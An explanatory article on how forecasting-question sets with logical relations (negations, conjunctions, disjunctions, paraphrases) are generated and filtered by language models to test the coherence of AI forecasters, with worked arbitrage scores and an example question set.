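# Automatically Generating Logically Related Forecasting Questions to Test Coherence

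## What is a logically related question set, and why generate one automatically?

A logically related question set is a group of questions about the future whose answers constrain one another. The smallest such set is a question about an event and a question about its negation, such as "Will a crewed mission reach Mars by the end of 2035?" and "Will no crewed mission reach Mars by the end of 2035?" Exactly one of the two must resolve to Yes, so anyone who gives both a probability of 60% has made a mistake, and we can detect it years before we know the outcome.

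Researchers use such sets to test whether a forecaster is coherent, meaning that the probabilities it gives to different questions are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. A forecaster here is any system that takes the text of a question and returns a probability. In recent work it is usually a large language model, sometimes with a search engine attached. Language models now also write many of the question sets. Coherence is a much weaker property than accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster returning 50% for every question passes the negation test.

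### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question has a title, a body and a resolution date. The title states the question in one sentence. The body contains the resolution criteria, which specify what counts as Yes or No, by what date and according to which source. Resolving a question means applying those criteria and declaring the answer. The resolution date is when someone expects to be able to do this.

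The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, describe resolution criteria as the "backbone" of any question. Writers must define their terms and should consider what happens if the named data source stops publishing. They should also apply psychologist Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test by checking whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria came true. A clairvoyant might struggle with "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?", since countries now mostly fight without declaring war.

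Paleka and colleagues store each question with several other fields, such as its source and eventual answer, but show the forecaster only the title and body. The forecaster therefore can't see a deadline that appears only in the date field. Metaculus also requires the text to state the period a question covers for the benefit of its human forecasters, because the resolution date is often a guess and isn't binding.

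A question's title and body can also disagree. Paleka and colleagues print a sample question titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" whose body accepts a landing on or before December 31, 2030. A landing in June 2030 would therefore be a No by the title but a Yes by the body. This is an annoyance for moderators in an ordinary tournament, but a worse problem for someone who has to write the question's exact opposite, because the title and body have different opposites.

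### Testing before anything has happened

The usual way to grade a forecaster is to wait and compare its probabilities with what happened. This takes many questions because each event either occurs or doesn't, once, so a single outcome can hardly separate a well-judged 70% from a poorly judged 60% (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). Outcomes also arrive slowly. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known human tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Resolving questions takes work too. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, a careful person with AI assistance needed 13 minutes per question on average. Some questions are never resolved, and the same study reports that Metaculus has historically annulled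 about 8% of its questions.

A coherence test can detect errors in forecasts before the outcomes are known. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than of winning by at least 1%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one of the probabilities is wrong, though nobody can yet tell which. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They find that current language-model systems, which usually receive each question on its own, still commonly break such elementary rules. The same logic applies to distant events, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) extends the method to stock returns several years after the forecast date.

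### A check is a pair

Paleka and colleagues define a check as two relations, one on each side of an arrow. Write F(x) for the probability that the forecaster F returns for question x. Then a check has the form

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)).

R is a relation among the questions, and S is a condition on their probabilities. For negation, R is "the second question is true exactly when the first is false". Writing P for the first question and ¬P ("not P") for the second, S is

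F(P) + F(¬P) = 1.

The arrow holds because exactly one of P and ¬P resolves Yes, so the two answers, counted as 1 for Yes and 0 for No, always add to 1. The two probabilities are averages of these answers over the possible cases, with the same weights, so they must add to 1 as well. Every other check can be derived the same way, by listing the combinations of answers that the relation permits and finding which probabilities some weighting of those combinations could produce.

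S is the coherence condition. When a language model is asked to write the questions, R is the relation they are meant to satisfy. A violation is a set of forecasts that breaks S by more than a chosen tolerance.

Forecasts alone can't show whether two questions are logically related. If forecasts on two supposedly opposite questions add to 1.1, the forecaster has made an error only if the questions really are opposites. If they aren't, a perfectly coherent forecaster can also fail the check, and the violation is spurious. A badly written pair can also let an incoherent forecaster pass.

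### How large is a violation?

A forecaster that returns 0.50 for P and 0.51 for ¬P is strictly incoherent, but the discrepancy matters little because language models do not return exactly the same number each time they receive the same question. A useful score must therefore grow with the size of the discrepancy, and Paleka and colleagues base theirs on betting.

Treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices that a bookmaker has posted. If the prices are incoherent, a trader can place a combination of bets that makes money however the questions resolve. (Philosophers call such a combination a Dutch book.) Against fixed prices the trader could repeat the trick forever, and every violation would be worth an infinite sum. So the prices move as the trader bets. Under the rule that Paleka and colleagues adopt, a trader who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ dollars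 if the statement comes true, and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) dollars if it does not, with natural logarithms. The arbitrage score V is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For negation it has an exact formula:

V = −2 log( √(F(P)(1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P)) F(¬P)) ).

When the two forecasts add to 1, the expression inside the logarithm equals 1 and V is zero. If F(P) = 0.5 and F(¬P) = 0.6, the two square roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.4472 and √0.30 ≈ 0.5477, which add to 0.9949, so V is about 0.0102. The trader makes this profit by pushing the price of P down to about 0.45 and the price of ¬P down to about 0.55. If P happens, the first trade loses 10.65 cents and the second gains 11.66. If P does not happen, the first gains 9.62 cents and the second loses 8.61. The trader gains about one cent in either case.

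Paleka and colleagues count a question set as failed when V reaches that cent, 0.01, or more. They liken this to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency, and acknowledge that they had to choose some cut-off. The pair (0.5, 0.51) scores about 0.0001 and passes. The same gap produces a higher score near 0 and 1. For example, (0.89, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.6) both miss a total of 1 by a tenth, but the first scores about 0.057, more than five times as much as the second.

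### From software testing to forecasting

The idea of checking answers against each other is older than language models. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose output is hard to verify. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest, but one can run the program again with start and end swapped, and if the distance changes, the program has a bug. They note that this test does not apply to a directed network, where links run one way only, because the distance back may differ. This illustrates the method's main weakness, which is that a check works only if the relation it assumes actually holds.

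Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses that a relation only has to be defined once. Researchers can then use it to check any number of automatically generated tests without knowing the correct answers. His group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, on tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. They reviewed 937 of the reported violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real. Some of the false reports arose because the software had to decide whether two pieces of text meant the same thing. Forecasting avoids this problem because its outputs are numbers, which can be compared with arithmetic. The other false reports arose because rewording an input had changed its meaning unnoticed, and this problem applies equally to forecasting questions.

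In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) brought the method to forecasting with language models. They wanted to find errors in a system more capable than the people evaluating it, and they also tested chess engines and legal judgments. They assembled 380 forecasting questions, which came to 1,220 variants across four checks.

| Check | Questions | Variants of each | Total | How they made them |
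|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 2 | 350 | Pairs from an existing dataset |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 4 | 416 | GPT-4 wrote three rewordings of each; people removed invalid ones |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 5 | 250 | Partly by hand, partly by GPT-4, with filtering by hand |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 4 | 204 | Partly by hand, partly by GPT-4 |

The negation pairs came from Autocast, a collection of tournament questions that Zou, Xiao and colleagues built for another purpose in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022). To get equal numbers of Yes and No answers, they used an editing version of GPT-3 to negate true/false questions, then checked the negations by hand. Fluri and colleagues kept only pairs that resolve in 2025 or later, because the models might already have seen the answers to earlier ones.

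The monotonicity questions asked for quantities rather than probabilities, in five different years between 2025 and 2040. One example is the men's 100-meter record, which cannot get slower over time. Each Bayes' rule set had questions about two events, A and B, and two conditional questions linking them. The answers had to satisfy Pr(A | B) Pr(B) = Pr(B | A) Pr(A), where Pr(A | B) is the probability of A given that B happens. A and B could be neither independent nor linked by an obvious cause, so that the conditional questions would resemble ones a person might really ask.

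Fluri and colleagues' results are now dated. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, missed the negation condition by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of pairs, and exceeded the same cut-off, on a different scale, on 58.8% of the Bayes' rule sets. The method has lasted, as has its requirement that a human be able to verify the relation among the questions. In 2023, humans tried to verify it themselves.

### Why people cannot check every set

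Even at this size, the checking didn't catch every error. One of the published paraphrase examples takes a question about armed conflict between the United States and China leading to at least 100 deaths before 2050 and changes the threshold to "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties ordinarily include the wounded, so the second event is broader than the first, and a forecaster who gives it a higher probability has read the questions correctly. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some unsound checks.

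Those questions were single sentences, but a question with full resolution criteria takes a paragraph, so checking a pair means comparing two paragraphs for differences in date, source and definition. Paleka and colleagues tested most of their forecasters on 5,000 question sets covering ten kinds of check. At a guess of five minutes per set, one person would need more than 400 hours to read them all. The test data of Yuan and colleagues contain 1,587 seed questions, which are ordinary forecasting questions used to derive others. Each seed gets a negation and at least two further questions that divide up the remaining possibilities, for a total of at least 4,761 derived questions. Each event also gets a series of broader and narrower versions, which add to that total. Terragni checked 937 violations by hand, probably fewer than one in a hundred of the violations his tests produced.

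People can still usefully check a sample of the question sets, but if every set is to be checked before use, a machine has to do it.

### The stages of a pipeline

Paleka and colleagues built a full pipeline that starts by collecting seed questions from forecasting platforms, news articles, or a language model given a list of topics. A language model, the generator, then takes a seed and writes the title and body of its negation, or takes two seeds and writes one question about both events. Ordinary code works out the new resolution date.

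A further call to a language model, the judge, then checks the finished set and rejects it if the questions are not related as intended, for example if the second question's resolution criteria are not the negation of the first's. The judge replaces the human reader used in 2023, and much of the difficulty of the subject now lies in this step.

The surviving questions then go to the forecaster, each in a separate query, because a forecaster that sees a question and its opposite together can subtract its first probability from 1 to get the second. Fluri and colleagues tried something similar by instructing GPT-4 to write out the opposite question before answering and to keep the two probabilities complementary. The share of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation, the check the prompt described, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases.

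Scoring is the last stage and the only fully mechanical one. A formula gives each set of forecasts a score, and the set fails if that score is 0.01 or higher. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues scored o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and 58% of the negation pairs from platform questions failed. That figure includes any pairs that the judge wrongly accepted as true negations.

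## Where do the seed questions come from?

The quality of a question set depends first on its seeds, because a badly written question and its negation make a poor test even when the negation is faithful. Paleka and colleagues drew their seeds from forecasting platforms, news articles and lists of topics. Much of the effort went into collecting answers to the platform and news questions, which they needed to test whether coherent forecasters are more accurate.

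### Forecasting platforms

The simplest way to get seed questions is to scrape them from forecasting platforms, where people have already written the questions and the answers are already recorded. Paleka and colleagues downloaded questions from Metaculus and from Manifold Markets, a site where anyone can open a market on any topic. They kept only questions that resolved between May 1 and August 15, 2024, and were originally scheduled to resolve in that period.

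The second condition removes questions that closed early, because closing early reveals the answer. If a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 has resolved by January 2024, the answer must be Yes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in an earlier benchmark had this flaw.

Just over 500 questions met both conditions, and 242 of them passed the quality filter. The main drawback of scraping is therefore that it yields few usable questions. Many Manifold questions concern their authors' private lives, such as "Will I lift weights today?" Dropping questions that few people have forecast is a common remedy, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that this also removes many sound ones, especially those that resolve quickly.

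Platform questions also come with public human forecasts, which may be in a language model's training data or search results. This could distort a coherence test, because a forecaster might copy the crowd's forecast for the seed question but have to estimate the probability of its negation without one. Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites in their forecaster's search tool, mainly to keep out information from after the forecast date.

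### News articles

For the second route, Paleka and colleagues collected articles from July and August 2024 through NewsAPI, a service that supplies articles from many outlets.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles collected | 1,019 |
| Articles judged usable | 744 |
| Rough questions | 832 |
| Validated questions | 221 |
| Questions after varying the entities | 4,763 |
| Questions with an answer attached | 2,667 |
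| Final dataset | 2,621 |

Some articles contradicted others. For example, one reported that Joe Biden had confirmed his candidacy for president, and a later one reported that he had withdrawn. To avoid questions with conflicting answers, the researchers measured how many named people, places and organizations two articles shared, and dropped the older article when the overlap was large. They then used GPT-4o to check whether each article described a concrete event clearly enough to support a Yes/No question.

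GPT-4o used the usable articles to write rough questions, each with a title, a body and an answer. It was instructed to write as if the date were October 1, 2023, so that the wording would not reveal what happened later. This is hard. For example, one article reported eight deaths in a listeria outbreak linked to Boar's Head deli meat. The model turned it into a question about whether the outbreak would cause more than five deaths by August 2024, which nobody could have asked in October 2023 because the outbreak had not yet begun.

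A second round of model calls rejected questions that broke the guidelines, reworded the others to be less specific, and checked each answer against the article. This left 221 of the 832 rough questions. A further step expanded these to 4,763 by changing the people, places or companies in them.

Finally, a language model from Perplexity with internet access looked up the answers. Paleka and colleagues discarded 2,095 questions because the model could not resolve them or because its answer contradicted the article. They report an error rate below 5% for this resolver, but they measured it on the platform questions, which already had known answers. The varied questions had only the resolver's answer. A wrong answer would distort a measure of accuracy, but it would not affect a coherence check, which doesn't use the answer.

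### Why news questions lean towards Yes

Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so questions generated from their articles tend to have the answer Yes. For example, an article may report that schools in Nevada are closing, but newspapers rarely report that schools in Washington are staying open. A forecaster that knew where the questions came from could therefore score well by leaning towards Yes.

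Paleka and colleagues countered this by varying each question within its reference class, the group of similar events it belongs to. GPT-4o replaced one or two elements of the question and kept its structure and date. For example, it turned a question about whether Tesla would finish upgrading the software of more than 1.5 million cars in China by August 2024 into one about Ford in the United States. Since no article prompted the Ford question, its answer is much more likely to be No. This method produced more than twenty questions from each of the 221 validated questions.

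In the *Pitfalls* paper, two of the same researchers later called this an "incomplete fix" because the variants are as oddly specific as the originals. Their clearest examples come from a different news-derived dataset, by Dai, Teehan and Ren. One of its questions is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would ask before the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset consists of such questions, though they concede the judgment is subjective.

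They also tested whether the wording of the questions gave away the answers, by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to guess from the wording alone. It was right on up to 80% of four-option questions from the same dataset, where chance gives 25%. On Yes/No questions, where chance gives 50%, it was right on only 55% of those from Metaculus and 59% of those from Manifold. The news questions therefore contained far more clues to their answers than the platform questions.

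A lean towards Yes cannot by itself cause a violation. Excessive detail in a question is more of a problem because it pushes sensible forecasts towards zero. If a forecaster gives an event 1%, almost any forecast for a broader event will be higher, so even an incoherent forecaster will pass a check that compares the two.

### Topic tags

The third route needs no source text. Paleka and colleagues gave GPT-4o a category, some tags such as "Brazil" or "NBA" to make the questions more varied, and six example questions to show the style. For instance, the category "Space" and the tag "Russia" produced "Will Russia launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030?"

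The model first wrote only titles, and the researchers removed near-duplicates using text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can find two versions of a question even when they share few words. GPT-4o then wrote a body and a resolution date for each remaining title, which produced 1,000 questions, all resolving in or by 2028.

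Generating seed questions with a language model is cheap and lets researchers choose any deadline, but nobody knows the answers yet. The questions also depend on what the model knows. In earlier experiments, Bosse and colleagues found that language models without web research tend to write plausible but invalid questions, such as whether a space mission will launch in 2025 when the agency has already moved it to 2026. The models also invented sources for resolving the questions. When asked directly for varied topics, a model kept repeating itself.

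### The quality filter

Seeds from all three routes went through the same filter. GPT-4o checked whether each question's title and body agreed, whether its resolution criteria were clear and precise, and whether it concerned real-world events. Paleka and colleagues discarded any question that failed. More than half of the scraped questions failed, even though people had written them for public platforms.

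To develop the filter, the researchers reviewed generated questions using a feedback form. It had fields for irrelevant information, wrong or unintuitive criteria, excessive detail, ambiguities and missing edge cases, and space to rewrite the question or explain why it should be discarded. One published entry is about whether the United Kingdom will deploy a public surveillance system with real-time facial recognition by 2025. The draft accepted reports from three major news organizations, "e.g., BBC, The Guardian, Reuters". The reviewer objected that the draft didn't specify which organizations count, and replaced the examples with a fixed list of six. The researchers used such comments to improve the prompts and the example questions in them.

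### Question writing since 2024

The filter and all three routes relied on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Two teams with newer systems have published figures on how often their questions are faulty. Neither team was writing seeds for coherence tests, but their results show what automatic question writing can now achieve.

Bosse and colleagues started from 2,500 texts, mostly recent news articles but including 500 revenue forecasts for large American companies. Language-model agents that could search the web and read pages proposed up to seven rough questions for each text. Other agents added definitions, dates and sources. Bosse and colleagues instructed the agents to aim for questions that a reasonable forecaster would put between 5% and 95%, and to adjust numerical thresholds to make the outcome as uncertain as possible.

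This produced 14,073 questions. Three more agents then rated each question for its value as a forecasting task, its clarity, and whether an AI agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three passed. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the original set.

The agents wrote these questions in the autumn of 2025, before the outcomes were known, which avoids the main bias of the older news-based method. Only 29% resolved Yes, close to the usual rate on Metaculus. Some patterns remained, however. For example, questions about whether a large institution would act on an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No.

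To measure how often their questions were faulty, Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve a random 100 of them by hand. The expert found that 3 should have been annulled. One lost its data source because of the US government shutdown, and the other two named sources that did not publish the required data. The researchers estimate that 3.9% of all their questions should be annulled, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is above 3% because they start by assuming that every rate is equally likely, which gives 4/102. From the same expert's answers, they estimate that their automatic resolver is wrong about 4.9% of the time.

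In the second, expert forecasters read 149 questions and rejected 12 of them, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They called another 25 resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, which leaves 112 that they accepted. (The paper prints 122, but its own total and percentages give 112.)

The 8.1% is the more useful figure for coherence tests. An ambiguity leads to an annulment only if events fall in the unclear area. For example, a question that doesn't say whether a ceasefire of a few hours counts can still be resolved if there is no ceasefire that year. But a forecaster has to assign probabilities to everything that could happen, so the ambiguity can affect its forecasts whatever the outcome.

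Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. Their questions, intended as training data for forecasters, require a short answer, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, instead of a probability. Anyone who wanted to negate these questions would first have to turn them into Yes/No questions.

The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 744,963 questions from 248,321 news articles. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, marked 60% of them invalid, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. It then chose the best remaining question from each article. Over 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer in their text, which the instructions had forbidden, so the model rewrote or rejected them. Further filters removed questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024. This left 52,183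 questions, or 7% of the original number.

As a check, Chandak and colleagues gave another model each question together with its source article, and the model answered 95% of them correctly. This shows that the articles usually contain the expected answer. It is only weak evidence that the resolution criteria are sound, since a model can often find the right name in an article even when the question is loosely worded.

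OpenAI's o4-mini-high, used for a smaller set, produced 207 usable questions from 500 articles. That is about twice the rate of the cheaper model, which produced about one for every five articles, but o4-mini-high cost about ten times as much. For the final test set, the researchers started with 1,000 questions from the more expensive model, removed those that a model with web search could not answer or that had resolved too early, and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 302.

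### The choice of seeds changes the result

Yuan and colleagues took their seed questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that regularly releases new questions, instead of generating their own. Of their 1,587 test questions, 243 come from prediction markets. The other 1,344 come from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices, and follow fixed templates. A typical question is whether a company's share price will close higher on one date than on another. Many of the template questions differ only in their resolution date, so they cover fewer than 1,344 separate topics.

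GPT-5.1 with web search produced very different results on the two kinds of seed. For an event and its negation, the average squared difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 1 was 0.077 on market questions and 0.016 on dataset questions. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 28 and 13 percentage points. For partitions, which are groups of questions where exactly one must resolve Yes, the error was larger on dataset questions, at 0.328 compared with 0.120 on market questions.

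One possible explanation is that templates have simple opposites, so a forecaster that gives about 50% to both a rise and its negation will pass. If it then gives too much probability to each of several sizes of fall, the probabilities in the partition will add up to well over 1. Another is that the more complicated wording of market questions leads to more spurious violations. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the averages, but the averages do show that two forecasters' scores can't be compared directly if they come from different sets of seeds.

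### Defects that derived questions inherit

Faults in a seed question's text are more serious than a wrong answer, because the generator writes every derived question from that text. Such faults include a title and body that disagree, a term with two definitions, a source that may never publish the data, and a premise that is already false.

The judge may not catch an ambiguous definition in a seed question, because a negation that copies the definition is still faithful to the seed. The forecaster may then interpret the definition differently in the seed and the negation.

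Changing the entities in a seed question to make new ones also copies the seed's faults. One news seed from Paleka and colleagues defines a "successful" harvest in India both as one that at least matches the five-year average and as one at least 5% above it, and the variant about Pakistan repeats the contradiction. All 2,621 questions in the final news dataset derive from at most 221 validated ones, so a single fault can appear many times.

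Combining seeds further raises the risk of including a flawed one. Suppose that 8.1% of seeds are flawed, the share that Bosse and colleagues' experts rejected, and that flaws occur independently. A question set built from two seeds has a 15.5% chance of containing at least one flawed seed (1 − 0.919²), and one built from three has a 22.4% chance.

Clear instructions can settle some conflicts between a question's text and its resolution criteria. Yuan and colleagues told their forecaster to follow the criteria wherever the two disagree. This works for a derived question only if the generator followed the same rule when writing it.

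## How does a pipeline write negations, paraphrases, conjunctions and disjunctions?

Once seed questions have passed the quality filter, a pipeline can derive others from them. It needs one seed for a negation or a paraphrase, and two for a conjunction, which asks whether both events happen, or a disjunction, which asks whether at least one does. In each case, Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the new title and body and used ordinary code to set the resolution date.

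When a question is built from two seeds, the code can give it the later of their resolution dates. If one seed resolves on June 30, 2027 and the other on December 31, 2028, the combined question gets the December date, because both answers should be available by then. This rule only sets the date field, so the generator can still write a wrong deadline into the question's text. It is unclear how much the date field matters, because Paleka and colleagues write in one appendix that forecasters see only the title and body, but the input format in another appendix also includes the resolution date.

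### Negations and paraphrases

A negation has to reverse the seed's answer in every case, including the unusual ones. One sample seed asks whether Russia will launch a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030, and under the rules in its body, it resolves No if public information is unclear. Its negation therefore has to resolve Yes in that case. If the generator copies the clause unchanged, both questions resolve No when information is unclear, and a coherent forecaster's two probabilities will add to less than 1. The generator has to negate the whole resolution rule, not just the event.

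A paraphrase must change a question's wording without changing its resolution rule. Every phrase reworded in the body adds a risk of changing the meaning.

Newer models rarely seem to fail at negation. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, write the negations of their ForecastBench questions, and their judge rejected only 1 of 1,581. Most of those questions follow fixed templates and have simple opposites, so the failure rate may be higher for questions with a paragraph of criteria. Yuan and colleagues did not generate conjunctions or disjunctions.

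### Coherence conditions for combined questions

Any two events P and Q have four possible outcomes: both happen, only P happens, only Q happens, or neither happens. Call the probabilities of these outcomes a, b, c and d, which add to 1. P has probability a + b, and Q has probability a + c. The conjunction P∧Q has probability a, and the disjunction P∨Q has probability a + b + c. The conditions for six of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks follow from these probabilities.

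| Check | Questions | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | P, ¬P | F(P) + F(¬P) = 1 | Exactly one of the two resolves Yes |
| PARAPHRASE | P, Q with the same meaning | F(P) = F(Q) | Both resolve Yes in exactly the same cases |
| AND | P, Q, P∧Q | F(P∧Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | a is at most a + b and at most a + c; the lower limit F(P) + F(Q) − 1 equals a − d, which is at most a |
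| OR | P, Q, P∨Q | F(P∨Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum | a + b + c includes every case of P and of Q; F(P) + F(Q) counts a twice |
| ANDOR | P, Q, P∧Q, P∨Q | F(P∧Q) + F(P∨Q) = F(P) + F(Q) | Both sides equal 2a + b + c |
| BUT | P, ¬P∧Q, P∨Q | F(P∨Q) = F(P) + F(¬P∧Q) | a + b + c splits into a + b and c |

The BUT check is named for its middle question, whether Q happens but P does not. To write it, the generator has to negate the seed question P and join the result to Q, and it can make a mistake in either step. The other four checks involve implication or conditional questions.

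AND and OR are weaker tests than the rest because they only set limits on a probability. If a forecaster gives P and Q 50% each, it can give the conjunction any probability from 0% to 50% and still pass. In the 2024 experiments, o1-mini failed 24% of the AND sets built from platform questions, but 65% of the ANDOR sets and 60% of the BUT sets.

o1-mini also failed 48% of the OR sets, which is odd because the OR condition is no stricter than the AND condition. Both permit equally wide ranges for any pair of seed forecasts. Badly written disjunctions are unlikely to be the main cause, because they would probably have made other models fail too. On sets built from news questions, o1-mini again failed 48% of the OR checks, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, failed 13%.

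The ANDOR equation can hold even when the four forecasts are incoherent. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of P and Q, 0.6 to their conjunction and 0.4 to their disjunction. Both sides of the equation equal 1, yet the forecaster considers it more likely that both events happen than that at least one does. A trader could profit by betting against the conjunction and for the disjunction. A program should therefore test the AND and OR limits as well as the equation.

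### Choosing which seeds to combine

Two seeds drawn at random usually have little to do with each other. Paleka and colleagues wanted to avoid questions such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lankan rice production grows 40% by 2040. They therefore had a language model rate 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the top 200 for each check. (This may describe only the sets built from platform questions, because they used 300 sets per check from news questions.)

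For each pair, the model first had to suggest why someone might want to know about the combination. It then scored the pair from 0, for a combination nobody would ever ask about, to 10, for one that could plausibly appear on Manifold or Metaculus. The prompt's example of a reasonable pair is Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and US economic growth exceeding 3.5% in 2025, because the election might affect the economy. Its example of an unreasonable pair combines the same election win with a new men's deadlift record in 2025.

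The 242 platform questions that passed the quality filter form 29,161 possible pairs. The 2,000 candidates cover about 7% of these, and the final 200 cover less than 1%. These 200 pairs are unusual because a language model marked their events as connected.

Connected events probably make a harder test. If P and Q are unrelated and have probabilities p and q, a forecaster can multiply to get pq for the conjunction and answer p + q − pq for the disjunction, which satisfies all the conditions in the table. If they are connected, it has to judge how much one affects the other, and make the same judgment in each separate query. A violation rate measured on relevant pairs therefore may not apply to random pairs. Even with the filter, a forecaster can be coherent without understanding the connection. If it always multiplies, it will pass every check even on strongly related events, though its forecasts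 for the combinations may be far off.

A pair of questions can also get a high relevance score but make a poor test. For example, "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" and "Will anyone land on Mars before 2030?" are closely related, but a yes to the first implies a yes to the second. Their conjunction is therefore equivalent to the first question and their disjunction to the second, so the ANDOR check only tests whether the forecaster treats paraphrases alike. The rating prompt has no instruction to score such pairs lower.

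Paleka and colleagues also tried generating questions to pair with a source question instead of searching for them. They gave GPT-4o the source question and asked for related questions about alternative outcomes, consequences and prerequisites. They then removed near-duplicates, wrote bodies for the rest, and built sets that all included the source question. This gives each source question its own coherence score, which researchers can compare with the accuracy of the forecast on that question. But asking for prerequisites can cause the problem in the Mars example, because if Q is a strict prerequisite of P, then "P and Q" means the same as P.

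### Instructions for writing a disjunction

Paleka and colleagues print one derivation prompt, the one for OR, and say they used similar ones for the other checks. In it, they ask GPT-4o for a question whose answer is Yes if the answer to either original question is Yes, and No otherwise. Most of the prompt deals with ways this can go wrong.

A disjunction written as "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between them. Paleka and colleagues recommend wording such as "Will either of the following occur: (a) P (b) Q?" wherever confusion is possible. The model may use a simpler phrasing if a natural one exists, and it may state details shared by the two questions only once. For example, in a published conjunction about AI laws in the United States and Canada, both seed questions have the deadline January 1, 2028, so the combined title gives it once.

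Even "either" leaves some doubt about whether it includes the case where both events occur. Someone who reads it as "exactly one" will estimate b + c instead of a + b + c, and the ANDOR equation will be off by a, the probability of the conjunction. If that probability is 15%, the misreading alone produces a gap of 15 points. The wording "at least one of the following" avoids the problem.

The instruction marked as most important is to keep all the information from both question bodies. The forecaster never sees the seed questions alongside the combined one, so it can't recover any detail the generator drops. If a seed about an epidemic requires more than 15 infections per 100,000 people and the disjunction mentions only an "epidemic", the seed and the disjunction concern different events.

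The title also has to make sense without the body, which rules out titles such as "Is the following true?" Other instructions cover unusual seeds. Some platform questions are single options from a multiple-choice question. For example, if a seed lists countries that might legalize human cloning and then adds "(Japan)", the model has to recognize that it asks only about Japan. If a seed already combines statements, the model has to keep their grouping, since "both A and B, or else C" differs from "A, and either B or C". It also has to keep the conditions in conditional seeds.

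Paleka and colleagues warn that writing a question body that matches the combined event is not straightforward. In 2024, they thought only the newest language models could do it.

### A complete ANDOR set

Two of the sample seeds, the question about SpaceX landing people on Mars and the Russian Moon question, show what the generator has to do, but both need repairs first. The Mars question's title and body give different deadlines. The Moon question's title is about launching a mission, while its body requires a landing and a safe return, so a crew that left in December 2029 and came home in January 2030 would count by the title but not by the body. The set below is an illustration, with shortened bodies and a common deadline.

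| Question | Title | Body |
|---|---|---|
| P | Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030? | Resolves Yes if, by December 31, 2029, SpaceX lands at least one living person on Mars and that person makes a documented excursion on the surface. SpaceX must confirm the landing by announcement or live broadcast. NASA settles any dispute. Otherwise resolves No. |
| Q | Will Russia land a crew on the Moon and bring it home before 2030? | Resolves Yes if, by December 31, 2029, Russian astronauts land on the Moon and return safely, alone or with other countries, and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, recognizes the mission. Otherwise, or if public information is unclear on that date, resolves No. |
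| P∧Q | Will both of the following happen before 2030: (a) SpaceX lands people on Mars, and (b) Russia lands a crew on the Moon and brings it home? | Resolves Yes if (a) and (b) both hold, and No otherwise. (a) By December 31, 2029, SpaceX lands at least one living person on Mars and that person makes a documented excursion on the surface. SpaceX must confirm the landing by announcement or live broadcast. NASA settles any dispute about (a). (b) By December 31, 2029, Russian astronauts land on the Moon and return safely, alone or with other countries, and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, recognizes the mission. If public information is unclear on that date, (b) does not hold. |
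| P∨Q | Will at least one of the following happen before 2030: (a) SpaceX lands people on Mars, or (b) Russia lands a crew on the Moon and brings it home? | Resolves Yes if (a) holds, (b) holds, or both hold, and No otherwise. (a) By December 31, 2029, SpaceX lands at least one living person on Mars and that person makes a documented excursion on the surface. SpaceX must confirm the landing by announcement or live broadcast. NASA settles any dispute about (a). (b) By December 31, 2029, Russian astronauts land on the Moon and return safely, alone or with other countries, and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, recognizes the mission. If public information is unclear on that date, (b) does not hold. |

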